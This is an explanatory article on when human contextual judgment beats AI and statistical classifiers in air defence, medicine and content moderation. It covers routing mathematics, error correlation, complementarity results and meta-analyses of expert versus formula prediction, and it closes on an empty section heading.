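# When human contextual judgment outperforms AI classifiers, and how to find out before deployment

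## What is being compared in combat, medicine and content moderation

A classifier is any system that assigns a case to a category or risk level. The term covers a paper checklist that adds up points for a patient's age and blood pressure, software that labels a radar track as an aircraft or a missile, and a large language model that judges whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Organisations like classifiers because they are fast, cheap and consistent, and because studies since the 1950s have mostly found that they do as well as human experts or better. But a person sometimes knows a fact about a case that shows the classifier's answer is plainly wrong. Contextual judgment means deciding a case by such facts, which lie outside the standard features that the system records for every case. The practical problem is to find out where contextual judgment helps, preferably before the classifier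 goes into use.

Many classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, a lung is collapsed or a post breaks the rules. A false positive is a yes where the right answer was no, and a false negative is a no where the right answer was yes. Counting either one requires a reference label, the answer that the evaluator treats as correct. A classifier can score well against a poor reference label and still be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital tool that was meant to find patients in need of care but predicted the cost of their care instead. Cost was easy to get from the records, but it made Black patients look less needy than they were.

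False positives and false negatives are seldom equally bad. Let p be the probability that the right answer is yes, and let C_FP and C_FN measure how bad a false positive and a false negative are. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP for answering yes and p × C_FN for answering no, so yes is the better answer whenever p is greater than C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). A doctor who thinks that missing a collapsed lung is nine times as bad as ordering a needless check should order the check whenever the probability of a collapsed lung is above 10%. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about how bad each error is.

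### The three tasks

In air defence, the cases are objects in the sky. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* manual defines combat identification as characterising a detected object well enough to decide whether to attack it. The manual divides the job into levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft or missile it is, and the intent behind it. No sensor measures intent directly, but the machine has signals for the other levels. *Positive Identification*, a drone-defence glossary page from C-UAS Hub, reproduces a US Army list of these inputs, including visual recognition, techniques for recognising an aircraft without its cooperation, and "identification friend or foe". In the last of these, one side sends a coded query and waits for the right reply.

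The Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, classifies objects with its radar and computer. Its crew then applies what Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls outside information and context. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. A crew may know that a friendly strike is due home along a certain route, that the enemy has flown nothing all week, or that a neighbouring radar has been producing false tracks. How much this knowledge affects the decision to fire depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until a person authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. To stop it, the operator has to be fairly sure, quickly, that the machine is wrong.

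People tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Hawley describes this happening to an institution. After the Patriot missile system appeared to succeed against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to place unwarranted trust in the system's automatic mode, which Hawley regards as one cause of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

A false positive in this task kills a friendly crew or civilians, and a false negative lets a missile through to whatever the battery was defending. When a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the mistake is discovered quickly. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, and that the US military confirmed "incorrect targeting" two days later. The reasons for a mistake take longer to establish. After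 the US Navy shot down one of its own jets in December 2024, about a year passed before *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) could report the published investigation, which pointed to rushed training and failed equipment. If a crew holds its fire and the object flies away, nobody may ever learn what it was.

In medicine the cases are patients, or images of them, and the categories are diagnoses or levels of risk. A risk score in an emergency department typically uses structured records such as age, vital signs and test results, while an image classifier uses the picture. The doctor can also examine the patient. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives this as the obvious example of information that a risk score lacks. A false negative leaves someone untreated, while a false positive leads to needless tests and treatment and, in triage, also takes another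 patient's place in the queue.

In medicine, the time it takes to confirm a diagnosis varies widely. A blood culture takes days, and a slow cancer may take years to show itself. Some outcomes are never known because doctors tested only the patients who worried them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. Treatment can also hide the outcome, since a patient who was correctly flagged and then treated may look like a false alarm. Imaging studies often avoid the wait by using a vote among specialists as the correct answer.

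Content moderation sorts posts, images, videos and accounts under a platform's rules on matters such as spam, harassment and incitement. The classifier receives the item, sometimes along with the surrounding thread, the account's history or the number of user complaints. A human reviewer can know that a word is an insult in one country and a greeting in another, that a photograph of a corpse comes from a news report on a massacre, or that two people trading abuse are old friends. A reviewer with a long queue and a few seconds per item may not know these things. A false positive silences someone who broke no rule, and a false negative leaves a threat or a fraud in public view.

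In medicine, a tumour's later growth can show whether a diagnosis was right, but no later event shows whether a post was harassment. The reference label in moderation is another person's reading of the rules, usually a majority of reviewers or the result of an appeal. Scoring a reviewer and a classifier against a panel of other reviewers therefore favours the reviewer, who shares the panel's training and blind spots.

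### The broken leg

The standard example of contextual judgment comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* opened the modern debate about experts and formulas. A man goes to the cinema every week, so a formula based on his past attendance gives a high probability that he will go this week. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

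A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact outside the algorithm's inputs makes its prediction wrong. The fact must be rare because the people who built the formula would have data on a common one and could add it. It must be decisive so that no one has to weigh it against other facts. If it were merely relevant (the man has a cold, say), someone would have to judge how much it changed the probability, and formulas tend to beat people at weighing many moderately important facts against each other.

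Meehl was writing against psychologists who thought statistics were of little use for judging individuals. One of them, Gordon Allport, held that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fallacy to conclude that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. The cinema example gives Allport some support, but less than it seems to, because the reason for dropping the formula is itself a generalisation about a class of people. The person using contextual judgment has put the man in a better class, people with freshly broken legs, who rarely go out to see films.

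Almost any case looks special to somebody who studies it closely, which can lead people to override a classifier too often. An override is a person's decision to depart from the classifier's output. With yes-or-no answers and equally serious errors, overrides help only if the classifier is wrong in more than half of the cases that people override. For example, suppose a classifier errs in 10 cases out of 100 and a person overrides it in 20. Even if those 20 include all 10 mistakes, the person fixes 10 answers and spoils 10, so accuracy doesn't improve. If the 20 include fewer of the mistakes, the person does worse than if they had never overridden the classifier.

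### Better on average, better on some cases, or merely informative

"Humans are still better at this" can mean that people make fewer or less costly errors than the classifier across all cases, that they do so on a group of cases identifiable in advance, or that their answers contain information the classifier lacks, even though they do worse overall. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Strictly, human advantage covers only the first two. It means that people make fewer or less costly errors than the classifier on a stated set of cases, and a claim of human advantage has no clear meaning without that set.

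Alur and colleagues ran an analysis that separates the claims. They compared three radiologists with eight image classifiers from the leaderboard of a public competition, using 500 chest X-rays. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the reference label was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Over all 500 images, they found no statistically detectable difference between the radiologists and the classifiers, so the claim about averages does not hold here.

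They then picked out the 148 patients, 29.6% of the sample, for whom all eight classifiers had answered yes. Anyone can identify this group before a radiologist looks at it. By the measure Alur and colleagues use, a correlation between answers and labels, all three radiologists beat every classifier in this group. But that measure gives zero to anyone who answers every case the same way, as the classifiers did here. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. Each classifier therefore made 42 errors, all false positives. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without the condition but missed 17 who had it, for a total of 41 errors. The other two made 51 and 41. If a missed collapsed lung is even modestly worse than a needless follow-up, answering yes for everyone in this group was better than relying on the radiologists.

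The evidence still supports the claim that the radiologists had information the classifiers lacked. Their answers separated healthy from sick patients to some degree within a group that the classifiers could not separate at all. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so the result understates what a doctor at the bedside might add.

In a second data set from the same work, participants looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet among photographs that the model had scored alike, the human guesses still tracked which groups had succeeded, so people had picked up on something the model missed.

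*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a small model in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The expert has access to both, while the algorithm has access only to X. An expert who registers only whether each quantity is positive or negative can make larger errors overall than an algorithm that uses X precisely. Even so, the expert's rough reading of U provides information that can't be computed from X.

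The claim about information is often the relevant one for someone deciding whether to automate. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) focuses on whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm that is feasible to deploy. Rastogi and colleagues use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a classifier together do better than either alone. Extra information makes complementarity possible, but somebody still has to combine the two answers well, and a person who overrides the classifier at will may lose the gain.

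### Four ways in which context might defeat a classifier

Rastogi and colleagues drew on research in psychology and computing to catalogue the differences between human and machine decisions. Their catalogue and one mechanism familiar from military doctrine suggest four hypotheses about how contextual judgment could outperform AI classifiers. The catalogue rests on earlier literature and simulations, and its 2022 list of things machines do badly is now dated.

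The most familiar mechanism is the one in the broken-leg case, where the classifier's input lacks the decisive fact. A risk score computed from this morning's blood results, for example, does not reflect that the patient has just turned grey. Information about the outcome that the person has and the classifier's input lacks is called side information. If side information explains the human advantage, that advantage should shrink when an experimenter hides the fact from the person, and also when an engineer adds it to the classifier's input. Engineers can add such facts more often now that language models can read free-text notes, so the hypothesis concerns a particular system's input and sets no permanent limit on machines. Extra facts can also mislead people. A judge who meets a defendant learns something that no file contains, and may read too much into it.

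Conditions may also have changed since engineers built the system. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases a classifier was built on and those it meets in use. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower sky, which is crowded and ambiguous, and where mistaking one thing for another is much more likely. The consequences of a false alarm had changed too, since almost any false alarm is tolerable in a nuclear war but not over an ordinary battlefield. This hypothesis predicts that a classifier's errors will rise after a move to a new place or period, and that people's errors will rise less. The prediction about people is far from guaranteed, since they have moved too.

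An opponent can make the change on purpose. *JP 3-01*, the US military's joint manual on countering air and missile threats, warns that known adversaries are skilled at camouflage, concealment and deception, and it makes telling real launchers from decoys part of target identification. Spammers do much the same when they misspell a word that a filter blocks. Errors caused by an opponent are not random, because the opponent looks for the classifier's weak spots and keeps using the ones that work. A person may notice that a target is suspiciously easy to see. But decoys fooled human observers long before computers existed, so people may have no advantage, or one that lasts only until engineers adapt the classifier to the trick.

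The last possibility is that the right answer depends on meaning or norms that people dispute. Suppose someone posts a complaint that quotes a slur a stranger shouted at them. Reviewers may disagree about whether to treat the post as a use of a banned word or as a victim's testimony, and the platform's rule may not settle the question. A person can understand the post better than a classifier does, but there is still no agreed answer to judge either of them against. If this is happening, the classifier's apparent errors should be concentrated in the cases where people disagree with one another. In those cases the error count depends on whose reading the evaluator adopts, and a classifier trained on majority votes may match the majority more often than any single reviewer does.

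## Theory of when a person can correct a classifier

Suppose a person and a classifier answer the same cases separately, and an evaluator compares both sets of answers with the reference labels. Every case then falls into one of four groups.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | both | person only |
| **Person wrong** | classifier only | neither |

The person's accuracy is the "both" share plus the "person only" share, and the classifier's accuracy is the "both" share plus the "classifier only" share. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy from the person's cancels the "both" share, so the human advantage in accuracy is the "person only" share minus the "classifier only" share.

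Routing means sending each case to either the person or the classifier. Perfect routing would be right whenever at least one of them is. Its accuracy would be the classifier's accuracy plus the "person only" share, so that share is the most that routing can add to the classifier's accuracy. Likewise, the most that routing can add to the person's accuracy is the "classifier only" share. Routing can therefore beat the better of the two by at most the smaller of these shares.

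Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these shares on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. Groups of three paid raters, who voted on each answer, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's language model Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, which accounts for the model's 2.8-point lead. Perfect routing would reach 78.0%. Most evaluators should expect less room for improvement, because Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

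When some errors are worse than others, the evaluator can do the same subtraction with total harm instead of the number of cases. In this example, the raters' errors would do less total harm than the model's if the errors that only the model made were, on average, more than 1.22 times as harmful as those that only the raters made (15.5 divided by 12.7).

Perfect routing can be a misleading target because the "person only" group includes lucky guesses. If a person and a classifier each answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, only the person would be right in about 25% of cases, and perfect routing would score 75%. No real scheme could beat 50%, because nothing about a case would show which of them had guessed correctly. Routing can improve accuracy only if something visible in advance indicates which cases the person is more reliable on.

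### How the case mix decides who is better

One such sign is the type of case. A case is context-dependent if its correct answer changes when a fact about its situation changes. For example, a violent sentence could be a threat or a song lyric. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are ordinary and 100 are context-dependent. The classifier is right on 92% of the ordinary cases and the person on 84%. On the context-dependent cases, the classifier is right 50% of the time and the person 80%.

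The classifier gets 828 ordinary and 50 context-dependent cases right, for a total of 87.8%. The person gets 756 and 80 right, for a total of 83.6%. Sending only the context-dependent cases to the person gives 828 plus 80, or 90.8%. The ranking depends on the case mix, meaning the proportions in which the different types of case occur:

| Case mix | Classifier alone | Person alone | Context-dependent cases to the person, the rest to the classifier |
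|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, 100 context-dependent | 87.8% | 83.6% | 90.8% |
| 600 ordinary, 400 context-dependent | 75.2% | 82.4% | 87.2% |

The person's accuracy on each type of case is the same in both rows, and so is the classifier's. The classifier leads by 8 points on ordinary cases, and the person leads by 30 points on context-dependent ones. If s is the share of context-dependent cases, the two are equally accurate overall when 8 × (1 − s) = 30 × s, so s is 8/38, or about 21%. An organisation that tests the classifier where 10% of cases are context-dependent and then uses it where 40% are would choose the classifier, although the person would be more accurate there.

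Routing helps most at the crossover, where it is 6.3 points more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. It gains 3.0 points over the classifier when 10% of cases are context-dependent, and 4.8 points over the person when 40% are. So even when the person and the classifier are equally accurate on average, it can still matter who decides each case.

In practice, whoever sorts the cases will make mistakes. A batch of cases is still worth sending to the person if more than 21% of it is context-dependent. If a rule sends the person 80 of the 100 context-dependent cases along with 100 ordinary ones, the person gets 24 more of the context-dependent cases right than the classifier would have, and 8 fewer of the ordinary ones. Total accuracy is then 89.4%, which is lower than with perfect sorting but higher than with the classifier alone. The calculation assumes that the ordinary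 cases sent by mistake are no harder for the person than other ordinary cases.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) built a more general model, with any number of case types and a person who sees the algorithm's output before deciding. They measure loss, where lower is better, and assume that the combined system's loss on each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's. In their example, two types are equally common, and the average loss is always 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the algorithm.

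In one version, the person's losses on the two types are 1.00 and 0.50, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. A person who mostly trusts the worse source on each type has an average loss of 0.79, which is worse than either alone. A person who mostly trusts the better source gets 0.53, still slightly worse than the algorithm alone. Donahue and colleagues then keep this second person's habits but make the types more different without changing either average, with losses of 1.15 and 0.35 for the person and 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm. The combined loss falls to 0.45, which beats both. So the two averages don't determine whether a pair achieves complementarity, and large differences between types can make up for imperfect choices about whom to trust.

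Despite its gain, the last version raises the loss from 0.35 to 0.46 on the type that people handle well. If the types were groups of patients, that group would be better off with doctors who had never seen the algorithm's output.

### Why people and classifiers err on different cases

Rastogi and colleagues group the differences between human and machine decisions by stage: defining the task, taking in information, processing it and producing an output. A difference at any stage can make either people or machines better at some type of case.

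People and classifiers may pursue different objectives. Most models minimise average error on a recorded outcome, whereas a banker deciding on a loan may also care about keeping the client. A banker who departs from the model may therefore be making a good decision by a different objective. Whether the case falls in the "person only" or "classifier only" group depends on whose objective the reference label reflects.

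Besides side information, such as what a doctor learns at the bedside, a person has different experience to draw on than a model does. A model may learn from a very large number of past cases, each with the same limited set of recorded facts. A person learns the job from far fewer cases but also has a lifetime of experience outside it. That outside experience should help most with cases that are rare in the records but familiar from ordinary life.

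When processing information, people rely on beliefs about what causes what. These beliefs let them generalise from one or two examples, but sometimes lead them to see a cause where there is only coincidence. People are also worse than machines at noticing small differences between numbers. A classifier should therefore do better when the answer depends on several slightly abnormal test results, and a person may do better when a strange situation has an obvious cause.

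Output includes the range of actions available. Rastogi and colleagues cite research on staff who screen calls about possible child abuse. A model could only recommend for or against an investigation using the information it had, while the staff could phone other people to learn more. An evaluation that makes everyone answer at once from a fixed file removes this advantage. Machines have the advantage in consistency, since the same doctor may judge the same case differently on two occasions and a standard machine-learning model won't, though a large language model that picks its words partly at random can.

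Rastogi and colleagues also simulated a person and a model that each saw some of ten facts relevant to a numerical prediction. When the two had no facts in common, the best combination tended to blend both predictions on every case. When they shared most of the facts, it was more often best to pick one of the two predictions for each case. So routing each case to either the person or the model is not always the best way to use a person. For example, if the doctor knows how the patient looks and the classifier has the blood results, the right answer may require both pieces of information.

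### Correlated errors and shared evidence

Error correlation measures how much the person's and the classifier's mistakes overlap. It is 1 if they always fail on the same cases, 0 if their errors are independent, and negative if they tend to fail on different cases. If both have accuracy a and their error correlation is ρ, the "person only" share is a × (1 − a) × (1 − ρ). If both are 80% accurate, perfect routing could add 16 percentage points when ρ is 0, 9.6 when it is 0.4, and 3.2 when it is 0.8.

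Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and language models. The raters were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right and only 37% of those it got wrong, so questions that were hard for the model were usually hard for people too. Sonnet and Google's Gemini had an error correlation of 0.60, so on these tasks people had more scope to catch a model's mistakes than a second model did. But low correlation does not guarantee a gain, since the two coin-tossers have an error correlation of zero and combining them does not improve accuracy.

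Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found an exact threshold of error correlation above which no rule that uses only the two agents' answers and confidence can beat the better agent. The threshold isn't usable as published. When both agents have accuracy a, the formula reduces to a² / (1 − a), which is 3.2 at 80% accuracy and would rule out nothing, because no correlation can exceed 1. Their shorthand, that the threshold is about equal to accuracy, gives 0.8 instead. They also say that nearly perfect agents need a correlation near zero for combining them to help, although both the formula and the shorthand give thresholds that rise with accuracy. A footnote restricts the formula to accuracy near chance, where hardly anyone would use a classifier.

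Their data do support the weaker claim that combining answers gains more when the correlation is lower. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, the average gain was 4.2% where the correlation was below their estimated threshold and 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, where it was above.

Two judges can make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the evidence about a case as a pool of separate cues, some available to the person and some to the AI system. Its overlap coefficient is the share of the system's cues that the person already has. The system's value to the person depends on how much it adds to what they already know, which can be very different from how accurate it is on its own.

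In one of their examples, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags them, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the probability is 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment. If both flag the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who mistakes the second flag for independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1%.

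Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and study its effect on people who make numerical estimates. The benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new evidence minus a penalty for using it badly. When overlap is low, advice from even a weak system helps. At intermediate overlap, only a strong system helps. A weak one makes people's estimates worse because they count the shared evidence twice and get little new evidence. At high overlap, the advice never helps, and the best choice is the person alone or the system alone.

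In their model, the system alone eventually performs best at every level of overlap if it keeps improving. This result depends on the assumptions that people never learn to discount shared evidence and that the system gets better at using a fixed pool of sources, which keeps the overlap roughly constant. New sensors or kinds of data could change the overlap.

### Choosing between two answers

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse what happens when a person gives an answer, sees the classifier's answer and then makes a final decision. They prove that, if the person always keeps an answer the classifier agrees with, the final decisions are more accurate than both the person's first answers and the classifier's answers if and only if two conditions hold. The first, "human correction", is that the person is right more often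 than not when the final decision sides with them against the classifier. The second, "algorithmic correction", is that the classifier is right more often than not when the final decision sides with it against the person. Human correction is the same as the rule that overrides help only if the classifier is wrong in more than half of them.

They also turn Meehl's ideas into formulas. Meehl's postulate becomes the claim that the algorithm is better than the person at recognising both cases where the answer is yes and cases where it is no. The broken-leg condition requires that the person is sometimes right to answer yes when the algorithm answers no, and sometimes right to answer no when the algorithm answers yes. The postulate and the condition can both be true, so broken-leg cases don't refute the claim that algorithms are better overall.

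The formal condition is much weaker than the cinema story. One lucky guess of each kind satisfies it, and it does not require a rare, decisive fact. Campagner and colleagues also give a version that they call equivalent, but it requires some cases in which only the algorithm is right. The original definition concerns only cases in which only the person is right.

They then apply the framework to seven clinical studies. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were correct when they kept their own answer and the classifier disagreed.

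| Task | Clinicians alone | Classifier alone | Final decision | Correct when clinicians kept their own answer against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
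| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the last three studies, the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the classifier alone. These were also the only three in which the clinicians initially did better than the classifier. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong classifier discourages people from correcting it.

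Their own counts suggest a different explanation, which is that the clinicians rarely gave in to bad advice but also did not follow most of the good advice. In those four studies, when only the clinician had been right, the clinician kept the right answer in 1,019 of 1,188 cases. When only the classifier had been right, the clinician switched to its answer in 677 of 2,016 cases. In the colorectal study, the doctors abandoned 540 of 1,494 right answers, a much larger share than in the other four, but they accepted the classifier's correction in 827 of 1,078 cases and did better overall.

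These studies can't show how the strength of a classifier affects people, because the researchers simulated the classifier in five of the seven, including all four without a gain. The X-ray study was also small, with seven orthopaedists and twelve images. The doctors sometimes changed their answer even when the classifier agreed with it, which made 16 right answers wrong and corrected 10 wrong ones. Their final decisions were still more accurate than both their initial answers and the classifier's, because they resolved disagreements well.

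Without results to count, an organisation usually can't be sure that a rule for combining judgments will work. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers rules that take judges' probabilities and return yes or no. The judges are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a judge gives a 70% probability, 70% turn out to be yes. The paper proves that unless a rule essentially always follows the same judge, there are situations in which it is less accurate than the worst judge.

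For example, a doctor and a classifier both assess 100 patients in each of two clinics. In clinic A, the doctor gives every patient an 84% probability of disease, and 84 have it. The classifier gives 10 patients a 30% probability, and 3 of them have the disease. It gives the other 90 a 90% probability, and 81 have it. In clinic B, they swap roles. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone makes 16 errors in one clinic and 12 in the other, for an accuracy of 86%.

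Suppose the rule is to follow the person or the classifier, whichever is more confident. For the 10 doubtful patients in each clinic, an 84% probability of disease exceeds a 70% probability of no disease. The answer is therefore yes for all 200 patients, which gives 32 errors and an accuracy of 84%. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. The 84% probability is correct for the clinic as a whole but badly wrong for the 10 patients on whom the person and the classifier disagree.

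Peng and colleagues identify one exception. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100% is always right, so it is safe to follow that judge whatever the other one answers. This supports using the classifier's answer by default and letting a person override only obvious mistakes, as with the man who has broken his leg. The exception holds only if people who feel certain are never wrong. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the person may be right much less than 95% of the time in the cases where the classifier disagrees.

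The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that fails in some situations may still work well in most. A guarantee requires either that the judges' errors be independent, which nobody can assume of a person and a classifier, or data on both judges' answers together with the true outcomes. In the example, such data would show that the classifier is better in clinic A and the doctor in clinic B, and acting on this would raise accuracy to 88%.

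For a new system there may be no such records. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows their own track record and can compare the AI system's forecasts with their own, but doesn't know how good the system is. This situation is common because it is easy to get a forecast from a model but can be hard to find out what is true. Let δ be the lowest covariance the forecaster considers possible between the system's forecasts and the truth, and let γ be the highest they consider possible between the system's errors and their own. Some way of using the system's forecasts is guaranteed to help if and only if γ < δ × s, where s is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own judgments that is noise.

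If δ is positive and the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition always holds. If the errors are positively correlated, the system has to be better or the person has to be worse for it to hold. The two sources are interchangeable in the mathematics, so the result also applies to an organisation that knows its classifier's record and is considering an untested human reviewer.

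Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Both figures concern forecasts rather than classification. Part of the correlation on ForecastBench probably reflects events that nobody could have foreseen, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

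### What theory leaves to measurement

The mathematics gives an answer only when someone has measured its inputs. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, stress that complementarity can be assessed only in hindsight, because it depends on reference labels that nobody has at the moment of decision. Past complementarity is evidence about the next case only if the people, the classifier and the cases stay similar. In the worked example, the ranking reversed even though neither the person nor the classifier had changed.

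An evaluator therefore needs the shares in the two-by-two table for each type of case, and an estimate of the case mix where the classifier will operate. A single table for all cases can hide a group that does worse under the combined system, as in the example from Donahue and colleagues. Finding the types is harder than filling in the table, because the evaluator starts without a list of context-dependent cases. A statistical test on past decisions can help by detecting whether people's answers reflect side information.

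The person's answers may also change once they can see the classifier's output. Shares measured from separate answers give an upper limit on what routing could achieve, but they don't predict what a doctor will do after seeing the classifier give a different diagnosis.

Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that it ignores both the size of the gain and what is needed to achieve it. A person and a classifier can satisfy the definition even if both are poor at the task. In the ulcerative colitis study, showing clinicians the classifier's answer and letting them reconsider produced 70 more correct decisions out of 4,336. Whether that gain justifies the second look depends on how long it takes and how much harm each error does.

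## What meta-analyses say about task features

Psychologists have been comparing experts with formulas on the same cases since before Meehl's 1954 book, and computer scientists now do the same with AI systems. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such studies and can group them by a feature of the task, such as how many facts come with each case, to see whether the results differ. If certain features reliably favoured people, these comparisons should have shown which by now.

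### Experts against formulas

Meehl's book covered about 20 comparisons between professionals' predictions and those of a statistical formula, on questions such as how well students would do at college and whether released prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* and reported that the formula had equalled or beaten the experts in virtually every one. They insisted on testing formulas on new cases, because a formula tends to look good on the cases used to build it. In one example, clinicians tried to detect progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. On new cases, a simple rule was right 83% of the time, inexperienced clinicians 63% and experienced ones 58%. After seeing the rule's answers, the inexperienced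 clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, still less accurate than the rule alone.

Of the 136 studies counted in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed the evidence on health and behaviour more formally and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Ties were therefore very common, and in those cases the argument for the formula is that it is cheaper and more consistent.

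The eight studies in which experts did better than the formula came from different fields, involved different kinds of expert and had no obvious feature in common, although Grove and Meehl had hoped to identify areas where clinicians have an advantage. They thought the most likely explanation was a combination of chance and clinicians sometimes having more data than the formula.

Formulas also predicted better than experts in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which both an expert and a formula combined information about applicants. For job performance, the correlation between predictions and later results was more than 50% higher for the formulas than for the experts, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation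 well.

All these comparisons required a recorded outcome and a standard set of facts about each case, since nobody could have built a formula without them. The meta-analyses therefore leave out tasks that lack either one, and people may do better on some of them. Few of the studies involved an opponent trying to mislead the formula, as happens in air defence and spam filtering.

### Why extra information seldom rescued the experts

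Kuncel and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the formula had information the experts lacked, but they allowed the experts to have more. Several earlier reviews also included studies in which the experts had more information. On the face of it, an expert who has the same facts as the formula and a few extra ones should never do worse than it.

One reason they do worse is that the extra facts can be less useful than they seem. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse against formulas when the data included an interview. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades less accurately after an interview than when they had only earlier grades and similar background facts. The interviewers also formed confident impressions of people who were secretly choosing their answers by an arbitrary rule. The vivid impression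 an interview gives draws attention away from duller facts that predict better.

Experts are also inconsistent, and may give a lot of weight to one applicant's work history and very little to the next applicant's. Kuncel and colleagues report that these changes usually make predictions worse, whereas changes that reflected insight into particular people would improve them. They summarize earlier reviews as finding that people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it.

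Dawes, Faust and Meehl also found that clinicians who can override a formula see too many exceptions, and so spoil more answers than they correct. This can happen even when an expert spots nearly every real exception. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are broken-leg cases, in which a yes-or-no formula is always wrong, and that the formula is right in 80% of the other 990. An expert recognises 9 of the 10 broken-leg cases but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases, about 50, for exceptions. Overriding the formula corrects the answers in those 9 cases and, by luck, in 10 of the 50 ordinary ones, but spoils the other 40. The expert therefore makes 21 more errors than the formula would have. To make fewer errors than the formula, the expert would have to mistake fewer than about 1.5% of ordinary cases for exceptions.

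It is hard to learn when to override a formula. An expert who notices something unusual has rarely seen enough similar cases to know how often it matters. Some mistakes also stay hidden because outcomes are known only for some decisions, a problem called selective labels. An admissions officer, for example, never finds out how a rejected student with a high score would have done. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding formulas less often, though in 1989 nobody had tested this properly.

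### Splitting accuracy into its parts

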